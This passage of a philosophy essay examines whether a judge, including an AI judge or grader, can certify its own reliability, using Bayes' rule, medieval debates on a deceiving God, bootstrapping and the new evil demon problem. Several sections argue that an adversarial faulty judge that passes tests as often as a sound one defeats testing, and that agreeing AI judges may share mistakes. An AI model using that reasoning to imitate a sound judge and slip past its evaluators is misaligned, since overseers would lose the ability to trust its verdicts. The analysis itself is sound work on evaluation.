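odds that the judge is sound after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | faulty).

The odds go up only if the fraction is greater than 1, so a passed test is evidence of soundness only if a sound judge is more likely to pass it than a faulty one. A test that sound judges nearly always pass may still be useless, because faulty judges may nearly always pass it too.

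Suppose the probability that a judge is sound is 0.9 before the test, and that a sound judge passes 99 per cent of the time. Suppose also that faults are accidents, and that a faulty judge passes 20 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the judge is sound is

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.978.

A failure would have been informative too, since it would have cut the probability to about 0.10.

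Now suppose that an adversary is behind every fault and makes its judges pass the test 99 per cent of the time, just as sound ones do. The pass rates cancel, as they did for the self-endorsing grader, so a pass leaves the probability at 0.9. The failure rates are both 1 per cent and also cancel, so a failure leaves it at 0.9 too.

The argument needs the adversary's judges to pass tests at exactly, or very nearly, the same rate as a sound judge. Suppose a sound judge passes 99 per cent of tests and the adversary's judges pass all of them. A sound judge would pass 500 out of 500 less than 1 per cent of the time, so a perfect record would lower the probability that the judge is sound from 0.9 to about 0.06. If the adversary's judges instead passed only 95 per cent of the time, a sound judge could typically multiply the odds that it is sound by a thousand with about 280 independent tests.

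In a more realistic case, an adversary might be behind only 10 per cent of the faults, while the rest are accidents. A faulty judge then passes with probability 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.279, and the probability that a judge is sound after a pass is

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.279) ≈ 0.970.

This is nearly as good as the 0.978 with no adversary. Repeating the test helps further. If accidental faults show up independently from one test to the next, a judge with such a fault would pass ten in a row about once in ten million tries, so ten passes almost rule out an accidental fault. But the adversary's judges keep passing as often as the sound ones. At the start they make up 1 per cent of all judges, against 90 per cent that are sound, so repeating this test can't raise the probability that a passing judge is sound above 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989.

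### Why a worst-case standard forbids averaging

We got 0.970 by averaging over two kinds of fault, with a weight of 10 per cent on the adversary. Premise 4 doesn't allow this averaging, because it applies to each permitted adversary separately, and the test provides no evidence of reliability when the adversary perfectly matches the sound judge. Making that adversary rarer changes the average, but premise 4 still applies to it.

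An insurer who covers thousands of judges would be happy with 0.970, because her total payouts depend on the average. But in some cases there are two good reasons not to average.

One assumption is that an opponent's choices, unlike accidents, depend on what there is to gain. A loose wire isn't more likely to fail because somebody relies on it. The 10 per cent might come from a count of past faults, made when little depended on the test. Once people rely on a pass, an opponent has much more to gain from faking one, so we can no longer use the old count to estimate how common fakes are.

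The other reason applies to a judge of last resort, which has to estimate for itself how common adversaries are. An adversary that can fake a passed test can presumably also fake a history in which adversaries are rare. The starting figure of 0.9 has the same weakness, so a strict worst-case standard rules it out too. The only remaining result is that the test doesn't favour soundness.

### Autrecourt and Buridan on how much certainty to demand

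In the fourteenth century, two philosophers at the University of Paris took opposite sides on premise 4, though both believed that God was powerful enough to deceive anyone about almost anything. In 1277 the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, had condemned 219 propositions as heretical, and the condemnation emphasised that God is all-powerful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its most important practical effect was a new level of sceptical doubt, because philosophers now had to ask whether God might be deceiving them. William Crathorn, who worked at Oxford around 1330, used the example of a torch whirled in the dark, which people see as a circle of fire. He wrote that God could keep that circle in your head for a year, and you would seem to see it outside you the whole time.

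Nicholas of Autrecourt wrote letters to the Franciscan theologian Bernard of Arezzo in 1335 and 1336. Zupko, in *Buridan and Skepticism*, translates their central claim as "the certitude of evidentness has no degrees". Evidentness is the quality of being plainly true, which separates knowledge from mere belief. Apart from religious faith, Autrecourt accepted as certain only the principle that contradictories can't both be true, and whatever can be reduced to it. An inference passes this test only if it would be a contradiction for its premises to be true and its conclusion false.

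If A and B are different things, we can say without contradiction that A exists and B doesn't, so nobody can infer with certainty from one thing that another exists. The look of a piece of wood doesn't prove that any wood is there, because God could produce the look without the wood. Autrecourt wouldn't even grant that he would probably feel hot if he put his hand in a fire. He thought that to call this probable, he would need to be certain that the two things go together at some time, and he couldn't be. He concluded that Aristotle had this kind of certainty about barely two conclusions in all his natural philosophy and metaphysics, and perhaps not even one.

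Bernard could avoid the problem by adding the premise that God is not performing a miracle. Autrecourt asked him how he could tell. Anyone who rules out an adversary by assumption faces the same difficult question, since a perfect deception would also make it appear that nothing unusual is happening.

Autrecourt may not have been a sceptic himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the period says he held the most radical scepticism of the Middle Ages, but its entry *Nicholas of Autrecourt* says he defended the senses and doubted only what philosophers claimed to know about causes and substances. *Buridan and Autrécourt* also calls his views critical rather than sceptical. In his letters he presented the worst consequences as absurdities that followed from Bernard's position. In a separate treatise he held that whatever appears to us "in the full light" is as it appears,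 and added that there is no further proof that this criterion is correct. So he seems to have trusted his senses without proof that they were reliable, even though his standard for certainty was about as strict as possible.

John Buridan answered arguments of this kind in his questions on Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. He conceded nearly everything about the deceiver. God can put images into our senses without any object, he wrote, and could make them a hundred times clearer than the ones that real objects produce. We know nothing about what God intends, so we can't rule this out. What Buridan rejected was the idea that evidentness has no degrees. He distinguished three:

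- Some propositions are absolutely evident, and anybody who understands them has to accept them. His examples include the principle of non-contradiction and "whiteness is a colour".
- Others are evident on the supposition that nature is taking its common course, in other words that God is not intervening. That every fire is hot is evident in this way.
- A weaker kind is enough for acting well. A judge in a court may hang an innocent man and still act well, if the witnesses and the other evidence make the man's guilt sufficiently apparent.

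Buridan said that the second degree is enough for natural science. He kept the premise about the deceiver's powers, but required a claim to knowledge to withstand only natural causes of error, such as illness, distance and coloured glass, and not deception by God. He thought that we can usually deal with these. A sick man finds sweet food bitter, for example, but we know that his illness has affected his tongue.

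Buridan admitted that God might be deceiving us, then ignored the possibility. An obvious objection is that he never showed that nature is taking its common course, which is what Autrecourt had asked Bernard to show. Zupko replies that Buridan wasn't trying to show this. He reads Buridan as closest to what philosophers now call reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it under normal conditions, whether or not the believer can prove that conditions are normal.

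I think this is a reasonable way to do science, but it gives Buridan only a conditional guarantee. If God is not intervening, careful experience of fire gives us knowledge that fire is hot, but the judge can't certify that God is not intervening.

Dreams are a harder problem for Buridan than miracles because they happen in the common course of nature, so ruling out God as a source of false impressions doesn't rule them out. He admitted that a dreamer can have an experience as evident as seeing something in front of him, and Zupko finds no criterion in Buridan's writings for telling the two apart.

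### What an unbounded deceiver cannot do

Augustine, who wrote against the Academics more than a thousand years before Descartes, pointed out that anyone who doubts must be alive. Philosophers call Descartes's version of this argument the cogito, from the Latin for "I think".

It works because the deceiver cannot make someone think "I exist" and be wrong. For the thought to be false, there would have to be nobody there to think it. This is a counterexample to the Academics' claim that every true impression could have a false one exactly like it.

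The cogito is not a counterexample to premise 2, because it certifies only one verdict and not the judge's reliability over a range of cases. "I exist" is true whenever a judge says it, even if the deceiver has corrupted that judge. Since sound and corrupted judges can both say it truthfully, the verdict is no evidence of which kind of judge gave it. A thermometer's power light is likewise correct whenever it is lit, however badly the thermometer measures temperature.

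Augustine's other examples have the same limitation. He was certain that there is either one world or not, and that if there is more than one, the number is either finite or infinite. Because this is true however many worlds there are, no illusion could make him wrong about it, but he also couldn't use it to learn how many there are or whether his eyes work. He also said that he could be certain of how things seem to him, even if nothing outside him matched. This adds to what he can know, but it still leaves out everything that people ordinarily use their senses to find out.

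A deceiver could try to corrupt arithmetic by changing the sum itself or by changing the judgment of the person doing it. Autrecourt held that no power, not even God's, could make contradictory statements true together, and Crathorn said that even God could not make a stone think. If it would be a contradiction for two and three to make six, no deceiver could change the sum. But a deceiver that can alter the judge could still make the judge accept a wrong answer. Buridan conceded that God could make us assent to a contradiction, though he thought that nothing in nature could.

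Buridan also asked some old women whether they could be sitting and not sitting at the same time, and they all immediately said that they couldn't. When he asked whether God could bring it about, they said they didn't know, since God can do everything.

Scotus's account of self-evident truths suggests a defence of arithmetic. He held that anyone who grasps the terms of such a truth, and puts them together, can't help assenting to it. If this is right, a person who sincerely denies that two and three make five hasn't understood what he is denying, and the deceiver can't make him both understand the sum and get it wrong. But the deceiver can still damage his understanding and leave him with the impression that he understands, and the defence doesn't give him a way to check whether he does.

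Some philosophers looked for a limit in the deceiver's character instead. Crathorn argued, much as Descartes did later, that a good God would not deceive us systematically. Buridan disagreed. He wrote that everything belongs to God absolutely, so God would not be acting badly by annihilating the whole human race, and it is hard to see why he would be acting badly by giving someone a false belief. The argument from goodness also doesn't help against a deceiver that isn't good.

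### Is a possible deceiver a reason for doubt?

The premises only describe what an adversary could do. They don't establish whether that possibility gives anyone a reason to doubt what the judge has told them.

Grundmann argues in *New Lessons from Old Demons* that merely considering the possibility of a deceiver doesn't remove a person's justification for a belief. A person can lose that justification by coming to believe something that undermines it, or by getting evidence for something that does, but considering a possibility involves neither.

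The arithmetic supports him, since a passed test still gives a confidence of 0.978 to three decimal places if only one fault in a million is the work of a perfect adversary. Someone who has already allowed for that chance has no reason to lower the figure when a philosopher describes the adversary vividly. Someone who had never thought of it should lower her confidence a little, and how much depends on how likely such an adversary is, not on how skilful it would be. But the more perfect the adversary's imitation, the less she can reduce the small remaining chance by running more tests of the same kind.

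Deception can become a serious worry if evidence for it turns up. Grundmann imagines a voice that announces that it is manipulating our experience, and then correctly predicts many surprising events in that experience. The best explanation would be that the voice is telling the truth. We could reach this conclusion from our knowledge of our own experience, which the deception doesn't call into question. Nobody has heard such a voice, which is a sensible reason to worry less than Descartes pretended to, although a deceiver who wanted to stay hidden would keep quiet.

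The fourteenth-century philosopher Adam Wodeham held a similar position. He denied that any clear mark would let us tell a true perception from a false one if God were deceiving us, but he still thought that perception is generally reliable.

The sceptic has a better argument than the bare possibility, based on a principle called closure. In the version Grundmann discusses, you are justified in believing something only if you are justified in believing that every alternative you know of is false. You believe that you have two hands, and you know that a brain in a vat, fed with artificial experiences, has none. So to be justified in believing that you have hands, you must be justified in believing that you are not such a brain. The sceptic says you can't be justified in believing that, because everything would look the same to you if you were one.

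There are two ways to resist the argument. One is to reject closure. Zupko suspects that Buridan would have done this for divine deception, saying that he can know there is a stone in front of him without knowing that the world is normal. Many people find that hard to accept. The other is to accept closure and ask how good our reasons for believing that we aren't brains in vats have to be. Grundmann points out that they only have to be sufficiently good, not infallible, so even a demon's victim might be justified in believing, falsely, that there is no demon. The sceptic can block this reply by insisting on reasons that no victim could have, but that again demands a certificate.

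Closure doesn't explain why we would need to rule out dreaming, because a dream can be true. For example, someone asleep in bed may dream that he is asleep in bed. Grundmann instead uses the principle that our senses give us justified beliefs only if we are justified in believing that they do. This principle resembles premise 5 but is weaker, since it requires good reasons to trust the senses, not a guarantee against every adversary.

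Philosophers disagree about where such reasons could come from. Some offer arguments that don't rely on experience, and some say that we are entitled to assume by default that we are awake. Others, including J. L. Austin, have held that dreams feel different from waking life, but using this difference to defend experience relies on experience itself.

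## Is a judge's record by its own lights evidence that it is reliable?

People can assess weather forecasters and mechanics well by checking how often they have been right. To find reasons for trusting the senses this way, people would have to check which past perceptions were right, which they do by using their senses.

### The goldfinch at the window

Alston gives the example of someone who looks out of the kitchen window and comes to believe there is a goldfinch outside. You could check by going to look yourself or sending a friend, but either way somebody is using their senses. You could set up a camera, but then someone has to look at the photographs. Alston also imagines an ecology so advanced that it could work out where the goldfinch must be, as astronomers located Neptune before anyone had seen it. That science would still rest on observations, and so would the facts about the garden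 used in the calculation.

You could nevertheless collect many such checks and argue from them. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, set out this track-record argument in five lines. In slightly simpler words:

1. On many occasions my senses indicated something about my surroundings, such as that there was a goldfinch outside.
2. These things were true.
3. So my senses indicated these things, and they were true.
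4. So my senses were accurate on those occasions.
5. So my senses are reliable.

A person knows line 1 by remembering what she seemed to see and hear. Line 3 joins the first two lines, line 4 restates the result, and line 5 generalises from a sample, as a pollster does. Line 2 is the problem, because she believes that there was a goldfinch because she saw one, and so relies on the same source that the argument is about.

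The track-record argument is epistemically circular because in accepting line 2 she treats her senses as reliable, whether or not she has ever thought about it. If a critic kept asking why anyone should believe line 2, she would eventually have to answer that her senses are reliable. The argument doesn't have what Alston calls logical circularity, where the conclusion is also a premise, as in "My senses are reliable, so my senses are reliable." Neither premise of the track-record argument mentions reliability.

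Alston thought the argument could still justify its conclusion. On his view, if you seem to see a tree in front of you and have no strong reason to think otherwise, you are justified in believing that there is one. You don't first need a justified belief that your senses are reliable. You can therefore be justified in accepting line 2 before you have any view about line 5, and the argument then gives you a justification for line 5.

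Alston rejects the demand that a belief about reliability come first, because the demand would never end. If seeing a tree isn't enough to justify believing it is there without a justified belief that seeing is reliable, then seeing plus that belief shouldn't be enough either, without a further belief that the combination is reliable. We have to stop somewhere, and he sees no reason not to stop with seeing itself.

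He admitted that the argument can't persuade someone who really doubts her senses, because she will reject line 2. It also can't satisfy someone who wants an argument for every premise, because within a few steps she will need the reliability of the senses as an actual premise. But he thought it could reassure someone who relies on her senses and has started to wonder whether she has any good reason to.

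But a fortune-teller can argue the same way. Suppose she sees in her crystal ball that it will rain on Tuesday. On Wednesday she looks in the ball to check whether it rained, and sees rain again. After a hundred such checks, the ball has a perfect record. Alston himself made this point in 1993. If crystal balls are reliable, a track-record argument can show that they are, and the same is true of any practice, "no matter how disreputable". He called this answer "a stone instead of bread" because people who ask about reliability want to know which sources to trust.

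On Alston's theory, the fortune-teller isn't justified, because her crystal ball isn't reliable. But she can't discover this from her record, which looks at least as good as that of the senses. Since an unreliable source can have such a record, the record doesn't certify that a source is reliable.

The two records may also differ in whether they can reveal mistakes. Alston supposes, for illustration, that 97 per cent of the perceptual beliefs turn out to be true. The senses can score less than 100 per cent by their own lights only because one look can contradict another, as when a second look shows that the goldfinch is a yellow leaf. If the fortune-teller sees in the ball whatever she expects to see, her second look will never contradict her first.

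### The driver who never looked in the tank

We don't have another way of observing the world to check the senses against, so perhaps we should put up with some circularity there. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a case without that excuse. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, tells it as a story about ten days. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to believe that it is reliable, and no other information about how much fuel is in the tank. On the first day she reasons:

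1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.

A driver's only evidence of how much fuel she has is her gauge. On the first day it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge is right. On the second day it reads "¼", so she concludes that the tank is a quarter full and that the gauge is right again. After ten days the gauge has a flawless record by her count, and she concludes that it is reliable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

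Most philosophers agree that Roxanne hasn't learned that her gauge is reliable, but reliabilism seems to imply that she has. She reads the dial reliably, and the gauge is reliable, so her beliefs about the tank have a reliable source too. Deduction and generalising from a sample are also reliable. Each of her beliefs is therefore justified by the reliabilist's standard, including her belief that the gauge is reliable. We also can't explain her mistake by saying that her argument wouldn't persuade a doubter, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge.

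The problem arises even without generalizing from ten days. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum changes the story so that Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either reliable or never right. She can then conclude that it is reliable after one glance at the dial.

Roxanne's notebook would show ten matches even if her gauge were broken, because she filled in both columns, "gauge" and "tank", from the same dial. It might look exactly like the notebook of a driver who had put a dipstick in the tank every morning, but that driver's ten matches would be very strong evidence that the gauge worked. A broken gauge that picked one of five possible readings at random each day would match the tank ten times running only about once in ten million tries.

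### Which theories let Roxanne succeed?

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects not just reliabilism but every theory on which a source can give people knowledge, or justified beliefs, before they know or have reason to believe that the source is reliable. For example, John Pollock and James Pryor have held that if a table looks red to you, you are justified in believing that it is red, unless you have reason to distrust your colour vision. Cohen uses the problem against this view in *Bootstrapping*. On this view, you could look at a red table, a blue door and a green book, note each time that the object had the colour it appeared to have, and conclude that your colour vision is excellent.

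James Van Cleve pointed out that a theory can still face this problem even if it says that a source gives knowledge only to people who know it is reliable. Coherentists, who think beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, can accept that requirement and say that, once all her beliefs fit, Roxanne comes to know at the same moment how full the tank is and that the gauge is reliable, even though she hasn't looked in the tank.

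The theory could instead require her to know first that the gauge is reliable. This requirement is sensible for a fuel gauge. But if it applies to every source, we cannot learn that any source is reliable unless we already know that some source is, which is the circle that Sextus described. Van Cleve concluded that we must either allow bootstrapping or accept scepticism, and he chose to allow bootstrapping.

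Someone who knows in advance that a source is reliable can still make the mistake of using its own readings as evidence that it is even more reliable. Barnett adapts an example from Jonathan Weisberg in which Charles knows that his barometer is reliable, but not whether it is perfect. For a hundred days he treats each reading as certain and records that the barometer was right. He then concludes that it is perfect. He was entitled to trust the barometer to some extent, but not to draw that conclusion from this record.

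### Where does the reasoning go wrong?

Weisberg (2010), in *Bootstrapping in general*, blames a kind of feedback. His No Feedback principle covers arguments that infer intermediate conclusions from some premises and then use those conclusions to support a final one. Such an argument fails if the premises alone would not have made the final conclusion probable enough. Roxanne's premises are ten dial readings, which by themselves are no evidence that the gauge is right. She inferred her intermediate conclusions, about the fuel in the tank, entirely from those readings, so they can't add support that the readings didn't already give.

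No Feedback doesn't forbid every use of a theory in its own test. For example, a student who puts 6 volts across a wire and measures 2 amps can use Ohm's law to calculate a resistance of 3 ohms. The law then predicts 4 amps at 12 volts. If she measures 4 amps, this supports the law, and she can tell that it does from the measurements alone, because the current doubled when the voltage did. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) nevertheless think that Weisberg rejects too much. They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science to argue that fairly modest restrictions can block the argument against reliabilism.

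Titelbaum objects that Roxanne could not have got any other result. Before she starts, she knows that whatever the dial reads, she will conclude that it matches the tank. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if the investigator

- is not justified in believing the claim at the start,
- knows that she won't be justified in rejecting it at the end, and
- knows that if it is true, she will be justified in believing it at the end.

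He argues that, apart from a few odd cases involving things like memory loss, a correct theory of justification won't allow such investigations. In his example, the King of England has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The King orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, with true stories if the rumour is true and convincing invented ones if it is false. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. But the King has no more reason to believe the rumour than before, since he had arranged to hear such stories either way.

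Vogel had considered a similar objection and was not convinced. If you check whether you are conscious, you can't get the answer "no", but you surely know that you are conscious. Titelbaum replies that you were already justified in believing it before you checked, so the check isn't a no-lose investigation. This seems right, because the objection is about tests that are supposed to give you a justification you lacked.

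Bayes' rule supports Titelbaum's objection. Roxanne's gauge was certain to pass her test whether it was sound or faulty, so passing doesn't change the odds that it is sound.

Barnett denies that self-checking is a special problem. He thinks Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed the tank was full. If you have no reason to think a gauge is reliable, you shouldn't simply believe its readings, whether you're using them to assess the gauge or for anything else.

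His account also tells us how far to trust a doubtful source. Suppose that a barometer reads either "high" or "low", and that it is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing at random. The probability that a given reading is right is then

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

So you should be 75 per cent confident in each reading. But the probability that ten readings are all right is ½ × 1 + ½ × (½)¹⁰, or just over 50 per cent, because it depends almost entirely on whether the barometer is perfect. Unless the readings are evidence for one possibility over the other, the chance that the barometer is perfect is still one half after ten days. If you instead treated every reading as certain, you would count ten successes out of ten, and your confidence that the barometer is perfect would rise to 99.9 per cent.

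I find Barnett's diagnosis the most convincing of the three for gauges and barometers, because it places the mistake before anyone starts compiling a record. It is harder to accept for the senses, since we would need some prior reason to think they are reliable, and it isn't clear where we could get one.

### Is some circularity harmless?

Richard Fumerton thought circular defences were hopeless. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote in 1995, and he took this as a reason to reject reliabilism and similar theories. Other philosophers think some circularity is unavoidable and harmless.

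Ernest Sosa distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, and reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's own sources. Perception can give you animal knowledge that there are goldfinches outside, and a track record can then give you animal knowledge that perception is reliable. Once your beliefs about the birds and about perception support each other, you have reflective knowledge of both. Cohen and Van Cleve object that this still makes knowledge too easy to get, since Roxanne could gain reflective knowledge that her gauge is reliable in the same way.

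Michael Bergmann thinks the answer depends on whether you have doubts. If you seriously doubt your colour vision, you can't use it to remove the doubt, because the doubt undermines any belief you base on it. But if you don't doubt it, and have no reason to, a circular argument may justify its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Roxanne is an awkward case for this view. She has no doubts about her gauge, but she doesn't know whether it is reliable.

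Lynch and Silva describe a disagreement that poses a stronger challenge to these defences. Susan forms beliefs about her surroundings in the usual way. When Sally seems to see a lake, she believes that there is no lake and that she is in the Matrix. She acts as if the lake were real, so she gets along well enough. Susan constructs a track-record argument for her method, then realises that Sally could construct one for hers. Lynch and Silva think that nobody could blame Susan for losing some confidence, even if her argument justified its conclusion.

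Sosa and Bergmann may be right that a person with good eyesight can become justified in trusting it. But her record wouldn't certify that her eyesight is reliable, because Sally can produce a record that looks just as good.

### What a failed self-test can show

Another of Barnett's examples shows why passing and failing a self-test are so different. Raymond is visiting an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" A knight says yes. A knave also says yes, because that is the wrong answer. A fool says yes half the time.

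Suppose that the three types are equally common. If the islander says yes, the probability that he is a knight is

1 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 0.4,

up from about 0.33. If he says no, he must be a fool. So a yes gives Raymond a little evidence that he has met a knight, while a no proves that he hasn't. As with the self-endorsing grader, the yes is evidence only because some unreliable islanders would have said no.

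Real self-tests often work like this. If Roxanne reads her fuel gauge twice in a minute while the car is parked with the engine off, and it reads "full" and then "¼", she knows without looking in the tank that at least one reading is wrong. If it reads "full" both times, she can rule out a needle that jumps about, but not one that is stuck.

Alvin Goldman made the related point that if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, it would give us many inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. Because what we see is mostly consistent, we have some evidence against random error, but not against a systematic error that keeps everything consistent. A worst-case adversary would choose a systematic error of this kind, just as it would send Raymond a knave rather than a fool.

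### Adding a second gauge

Now suppose Roxanne's car has two fuel gauges. Each is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound gauge is always right, and a faulty one shows one of the five readings at random each day. Each gauge has its own float in the tank, so whether one is faulty doesn't affect whether the other is.

Two sound gauges always agree. If at least one is faulty, they agree on a given day only one time in five. The probability that they agree on the first day is therefore

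¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅕ = 0.4.

The probability that the gauges agree and the first is sound is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅕ = 0.3. So if they agree, the probability that the first gauge is sound rises from 0.5 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If they disagree, it falls to about 0.33. Roxanne can compare the gauges without trusting either one first, and unlike her old test, this comparison can lower her confidence in them.

Now suppose both dials take their reading from a single float. If the float is faulty, both dials show the same wrong level. They agree whether or not the float is sound, so their agreement gives her no evidence that it is.

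She might also not know how the gauges work. The last column of the table assumes a 10 per cent chance that they share a float.

| Days of agreement | Separate floats | One shared float | 10% chance of a shared float |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 99.99998% | 50% | 85% |

*Probability that the first gauge is sound*

If Roxanne is sure the gauges have separate floats, ten days of agreement make her almost certain that the gauge is sound. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that they share a float, her confidence never gets much above 85 per cent, however long they go on agreeing. Ten days of agreement also raise the chance of a shared float from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, because gauges with separate floats would often have disagreed by then. The same worry arises when two AI judges agree, since they may have learned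 the same mistakes.

Roxanne can't find out by comparing more readings whether the gauges share a float. She could trace the wiring, or use a dipstick, which doesn't depend on a float. She would read the dipstick with the same eyes she uses to read the dials, which matters little when she is checking a fuel gauge but would matter if she were checking her eyesight.

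## Is it reasonable to trust a judge that cannot be certified?

A driver who doubts her fuel gauge can check the tank with a dipstick, but nobody has a similar check for eyesight, memory or reason. If we may trust only judges that have certificates, we may not trust any of these. Most philosophers who accept that a judge of last resort can't certify itself still think it is reasonable to trust one, but they disagree about why.

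### Out of the same shop

Thomas Reid argues in *Judgment* (2006), a modernised text of a 1785 essay, that we can't certify our own faculties. Even a mathematical proof that they don't deceive us would be no help, because we would have to trust them to judge the proof. Reid suspects that Descartes was satisfied with a weak argument for their reliability only because Descartes had never seriously doubted them.

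The sceptics Reid had in mind trusted some faculties without proof and demanded proof for the rest. Hume, for example, doubted the existence of matter and mind, but not of the thoughts and sensations he was aware of. Others made reason the judge of whether to trust the senses. *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles* (Alston, 1985) quotes Reid asking why he should believe reason more than perception, when they "came both out of the same shop". Reid argues that a maker who gave him one faulty faculty could have given him another.

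Alston develops this into a dilemma. Sceptics who distrust every faculty can't consistently make any claim, so there is nothing to discuss with them. Those who trust some faculties and demand proof for others need a reason for treating them differently. They can't cite the lack of a non-circular proof, because no basic faculty has one.

Alston adds that the lack of a proof is no ground for suspicion, since even a perfectly reliable faculty would lack one. Bayes' rule shows that he is right. If no judge of last resort can have a certificate, reliable and unreliable judges both lack one with probability 1, so its absence doesn't change the odds that a judge is reliable.

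Reid also imagines a defence lawyer who admits that the witnesses are honest and remember the crime clearly, but objects that nobody has proved that memory can be trusted. The jury would conclude that something was wrong with the lawyer.

The main difficulty with Reid's argument is that it supports treating all the faculties equally, which a Pyrrhonist can do by suspending judgement about every one of them. Reid admits that he could not argue them out of this position, and like Hume, he leaves it to everyday life to overcome the doubt.

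Faculties with a common origin need not be equally reliable. Alvin Plantinga's argument about evolution, which Machuca discusses in *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, suggests how ours might differ. Even if natural selection favoured reliable perception and memory because they help animals survive, it might not have favoured reliable beliefs about logic, mathematics or science. Trusting one faculty more than another would then be less arbitrary than Reid supposed, although we would be using reason to conclude that reason was the doubtful one.

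Reid also defended the senses on the grounds that everyone relies on them, nobody can help it, and nobody could live otherwise. Alston replies that we know these things largely by observing people, so they can't prove that observation is reliable. He still gives them some weight, because we could have found evidence against our faculties by using them. Studies of perception might have shown that what people believe they see bears no regular relation to what is there, but they haven't. Like other self-tests, though, this check helps only against accidental faults.

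### Reliable, but unable to show it

For reliabilists, a judge that is in fact reliable can give us knowledge whether or not anyone can show that it is reliable. The best-known version is Alvin Goldman's, from 1979. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* explains, Goldman held that a belief is justified if

- the processes that produced it are reliable in the kind of environment where the person formed it, and
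- the person had no other reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief.

Neither condition requires her to have an argument for her own reliability. This is a great advantage of the theory, because a four-year-old can know that there is a dog in the room without ever having thought about whether her eyesight is reliable.

In the early 1980s Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer raised an objection now known as the new evil demon problem. Imagine a twin who has had the same experiences as you since birth, seems to remember the same things and reasons in the same way. A demon has produced all her experiences, and nearly everything she believes about the world around her is false. Then:

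1. Your twin is no less justified in her beliefs than you are in yours.
2. The processes that produce her beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

Descartes used his demon to ask how you know that you aren't its victim. In the new problem, we assume that you aren't and that your senses are reliable. The question is why this should make you more justified than a victim who has been just as careful with experiences that seemed the same.

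Goldman tried two repairs. In 1986 he proposed that a process needs to be reliable only in "normal worlds", where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. We believe that perception generally works, so it works in normal worlds, and the twin's beliefs count as justified. But then our general beliefs are trivially justified, because they set the standard. A grader that forgets to carry would also count as reliable if we tested it only in worlds where its sums were right.

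In 1988 he said instead that the twin's beliefs are "weakly" justified, because she is blameless for holding them, while yours are "strongly" justified because your methods work. Laurence BonJour objected that the twin seems just as justified as you are. Blamelessness is also a very weak standard. A brainwashed person may be blameless too, and the twin's beliefs seem better justified than that person's.

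Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer questioned whether the twin is possible. What people can think about depends partly on what they have encountered, so someone who has never encountered a table may be unable to have our thoughts about tables. But suppose the demon starts deceiving a woman only when she is thirty, after she has encountered plenty of tables. It is hard to believe that she became less justified when the deception began, since she could not have noticed any change.

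Some reliabilists deny the first step. They say the twin has an excuse for her beliefs but not a justification, like someone who breaks a rule because of a fact she couldn't have known. Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña distinguish two senses of "justified". A belief is justified in the first sense if the person's method works where she is, and in the second if the method would work in a place without a demon.

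The distinction is useful here even if, as Goldman complained, ordinary speakers don't draw it. When we ask whether it is reasonable to trust a judge, we are mostly asking about the conduct of the person who trusts it, and the twin's conduct is as good as yours. But if you and she are equally reasonable, your reasonableness is no evidence that your judge is reliable. Reliabilism explains how trust can amount to knowledge if the judge is reliable, but it doesn't help you find out whether yours is.

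### What every inquiry takes for granted

Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, argued in 2004 that we sometimes have a right, which he called entitlement, to rely on a claim without evidence for it. When you count the coins in a drawer, you presuppose that your eyes are working and that you won't forget the number halfway. If you doubted either beforehand, you would have to doubt that the count was worth making.

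Wright holds that you are entitled to such a presupposition when you have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. If you had to justify it first, you would never start counting the coins, because each inquiry would require another before it.

This separates eyesight from fuel gauges rather well. Roxanne, the driver who tested her gauge against its own readings, isn't entitled to presuppose that it works, because she could check it with a dipstick. The check would presuppose only that she can see how much of the stick is wet, which is a safer assumption than that an untested gauge works.

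A critic can reply that needing a presupposition doesn't make it true. Wright himself saw a version of this problem and called it "leaching". If you merely trust that your eyes work, you run some risk that they don't, and the same risk seems to apply to everything you believe because of them, including the number of coins.

Wright also borrowed an argument that Hans Reichenbach had used to defend induction, our practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. If nature is regular, we will learn a lot by relying on induction, and if it isn't, no other method would have worked either. So induction does at least as well as the alternatives in both cases.

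That argument works when the only danger is that the world might be disorderly, but it fails against an adversary. Someone who trusts a swindler usually ends up worse off than someone who trusts nobody, because the swindler has planned for that trust.

### Carrying on as before

Alston came to think that his earlier defence of track-record arguments wasn't enough, since a crystal-ball gazer could use it too. In two books from the early 1990s he turned to a practical argument, which Lammenranta's *Circularity and Stability* sets out and criticises. He argues that we can't stop forming beliefs altogether. Our habits of using the senses, memory and reasoning are firmly established in our psychology and our societies, and we have no reason to replace them. He concludes that it is rational in practice to keep using them and to assume that they are reliable.

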